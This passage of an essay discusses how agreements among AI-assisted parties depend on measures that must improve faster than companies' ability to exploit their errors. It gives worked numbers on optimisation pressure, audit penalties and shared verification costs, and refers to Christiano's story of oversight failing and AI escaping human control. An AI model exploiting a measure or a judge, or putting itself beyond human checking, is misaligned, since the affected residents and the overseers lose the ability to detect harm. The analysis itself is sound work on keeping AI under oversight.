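Competitors could proceed in the same way, without needing a perfect measure of value at any stage. A rough measure of pollution might support a modest agreement to reduce it. Some of the money saved by the agreement could then pay for better instruments, which would support a stricter agreement. Krier expects delegates to develop similarly, starting with office thermostats and household chores, moving on to parking disputes and town planning, and perhaps one day helping with disputes between states.

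Nobody profited when a thermometer was wrong, but a company rewarded on a measure gains from errors in that measure, and better AI helps the company find them. Measurement therefore has to improve at least as fast as companies' ability to exploit its errors.

Suppose a measure can withstand 100 units of pressure before it starts to do harm, and companies now apply 80. Each agreement leads to a 30 percent improvement in the measure. If the pressure grows by 20 percent between agreements, the margin widens, and after five rounds the measure can withstand 371 units against a pressure of 199. If the pressure grows by 50 percent, the measure can withstand 130 units against a pressure of 120 after one round, but it fails after two, when it can withstand only 169 against 180. A limit on how hard companies may optimize could keep the pressure from outgrowing the measure, and inspectors can often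 check compliance by counting.

People also have to notice when a measure fails, which requires evidence that the measured parties don't control. Careful human judgment could provide that evidence, even if it is too expensive for everyday use. Suppose a company gains $1,000 each time it pleases the AI judge at the town's expense. If a panel of residents investigates one decision in a hundred and always discovers the truth, a penalty of more than $100,000 makes this unprofitable. The penalty works only while residents can find out what happened by investigating. In Christiano's story they no longer can, so no penalty would help.

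Users can also free-ride on each other's checking. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models how people decide whether to rely on AI systems and whether to verify their output. Habits that suit each user can create a prisoner's dilemma that lowers everyone's standards of knowledge, and the habits are then hard to change.

Suppose 1,000 people use the same delegate. Checking one of its deals takes $5 worth of effort and leads to an improvement worth 2 cents to each of them, or $20 in total. Nobody will spend $5 to gain 2 cents, but if every user paid half a cent towards each check, they would all gain. Hila proposes communication and institutional rules to secure this kind of commitment. The model is theoretical, but improvement could plausibly stall in this way. Better measurement is a shared good, so it needs its own agreement. That agreement is fairly easy to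 write, because an inspector can verify whether the users have paid and whether somebody did the checks.

A measure can also last too long because a company that has learned to score well on it will veto a better one if it can. Before anyone knows who would lose from a change, the parties could agree to replace the measure at fixed intervals.

The step-by-step approach is most promising for problems like parking, where mistakes are small, visible and easy to reverse. It is weakest where one serious failure could leave no chance to try again, as in a race to build AI systems that might escape human control. In that case, people may have to agree early to gain time, before they have good measurements. One reader asked Christiano why the people in his story didn't use AI negotiators to arrange an international halt while they could still follow events. He answered that this was feasible and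 might be the easiest way to avoid the story's ending. A halt could rely on counting chips, but it would have to come while people could still check the count themselves.
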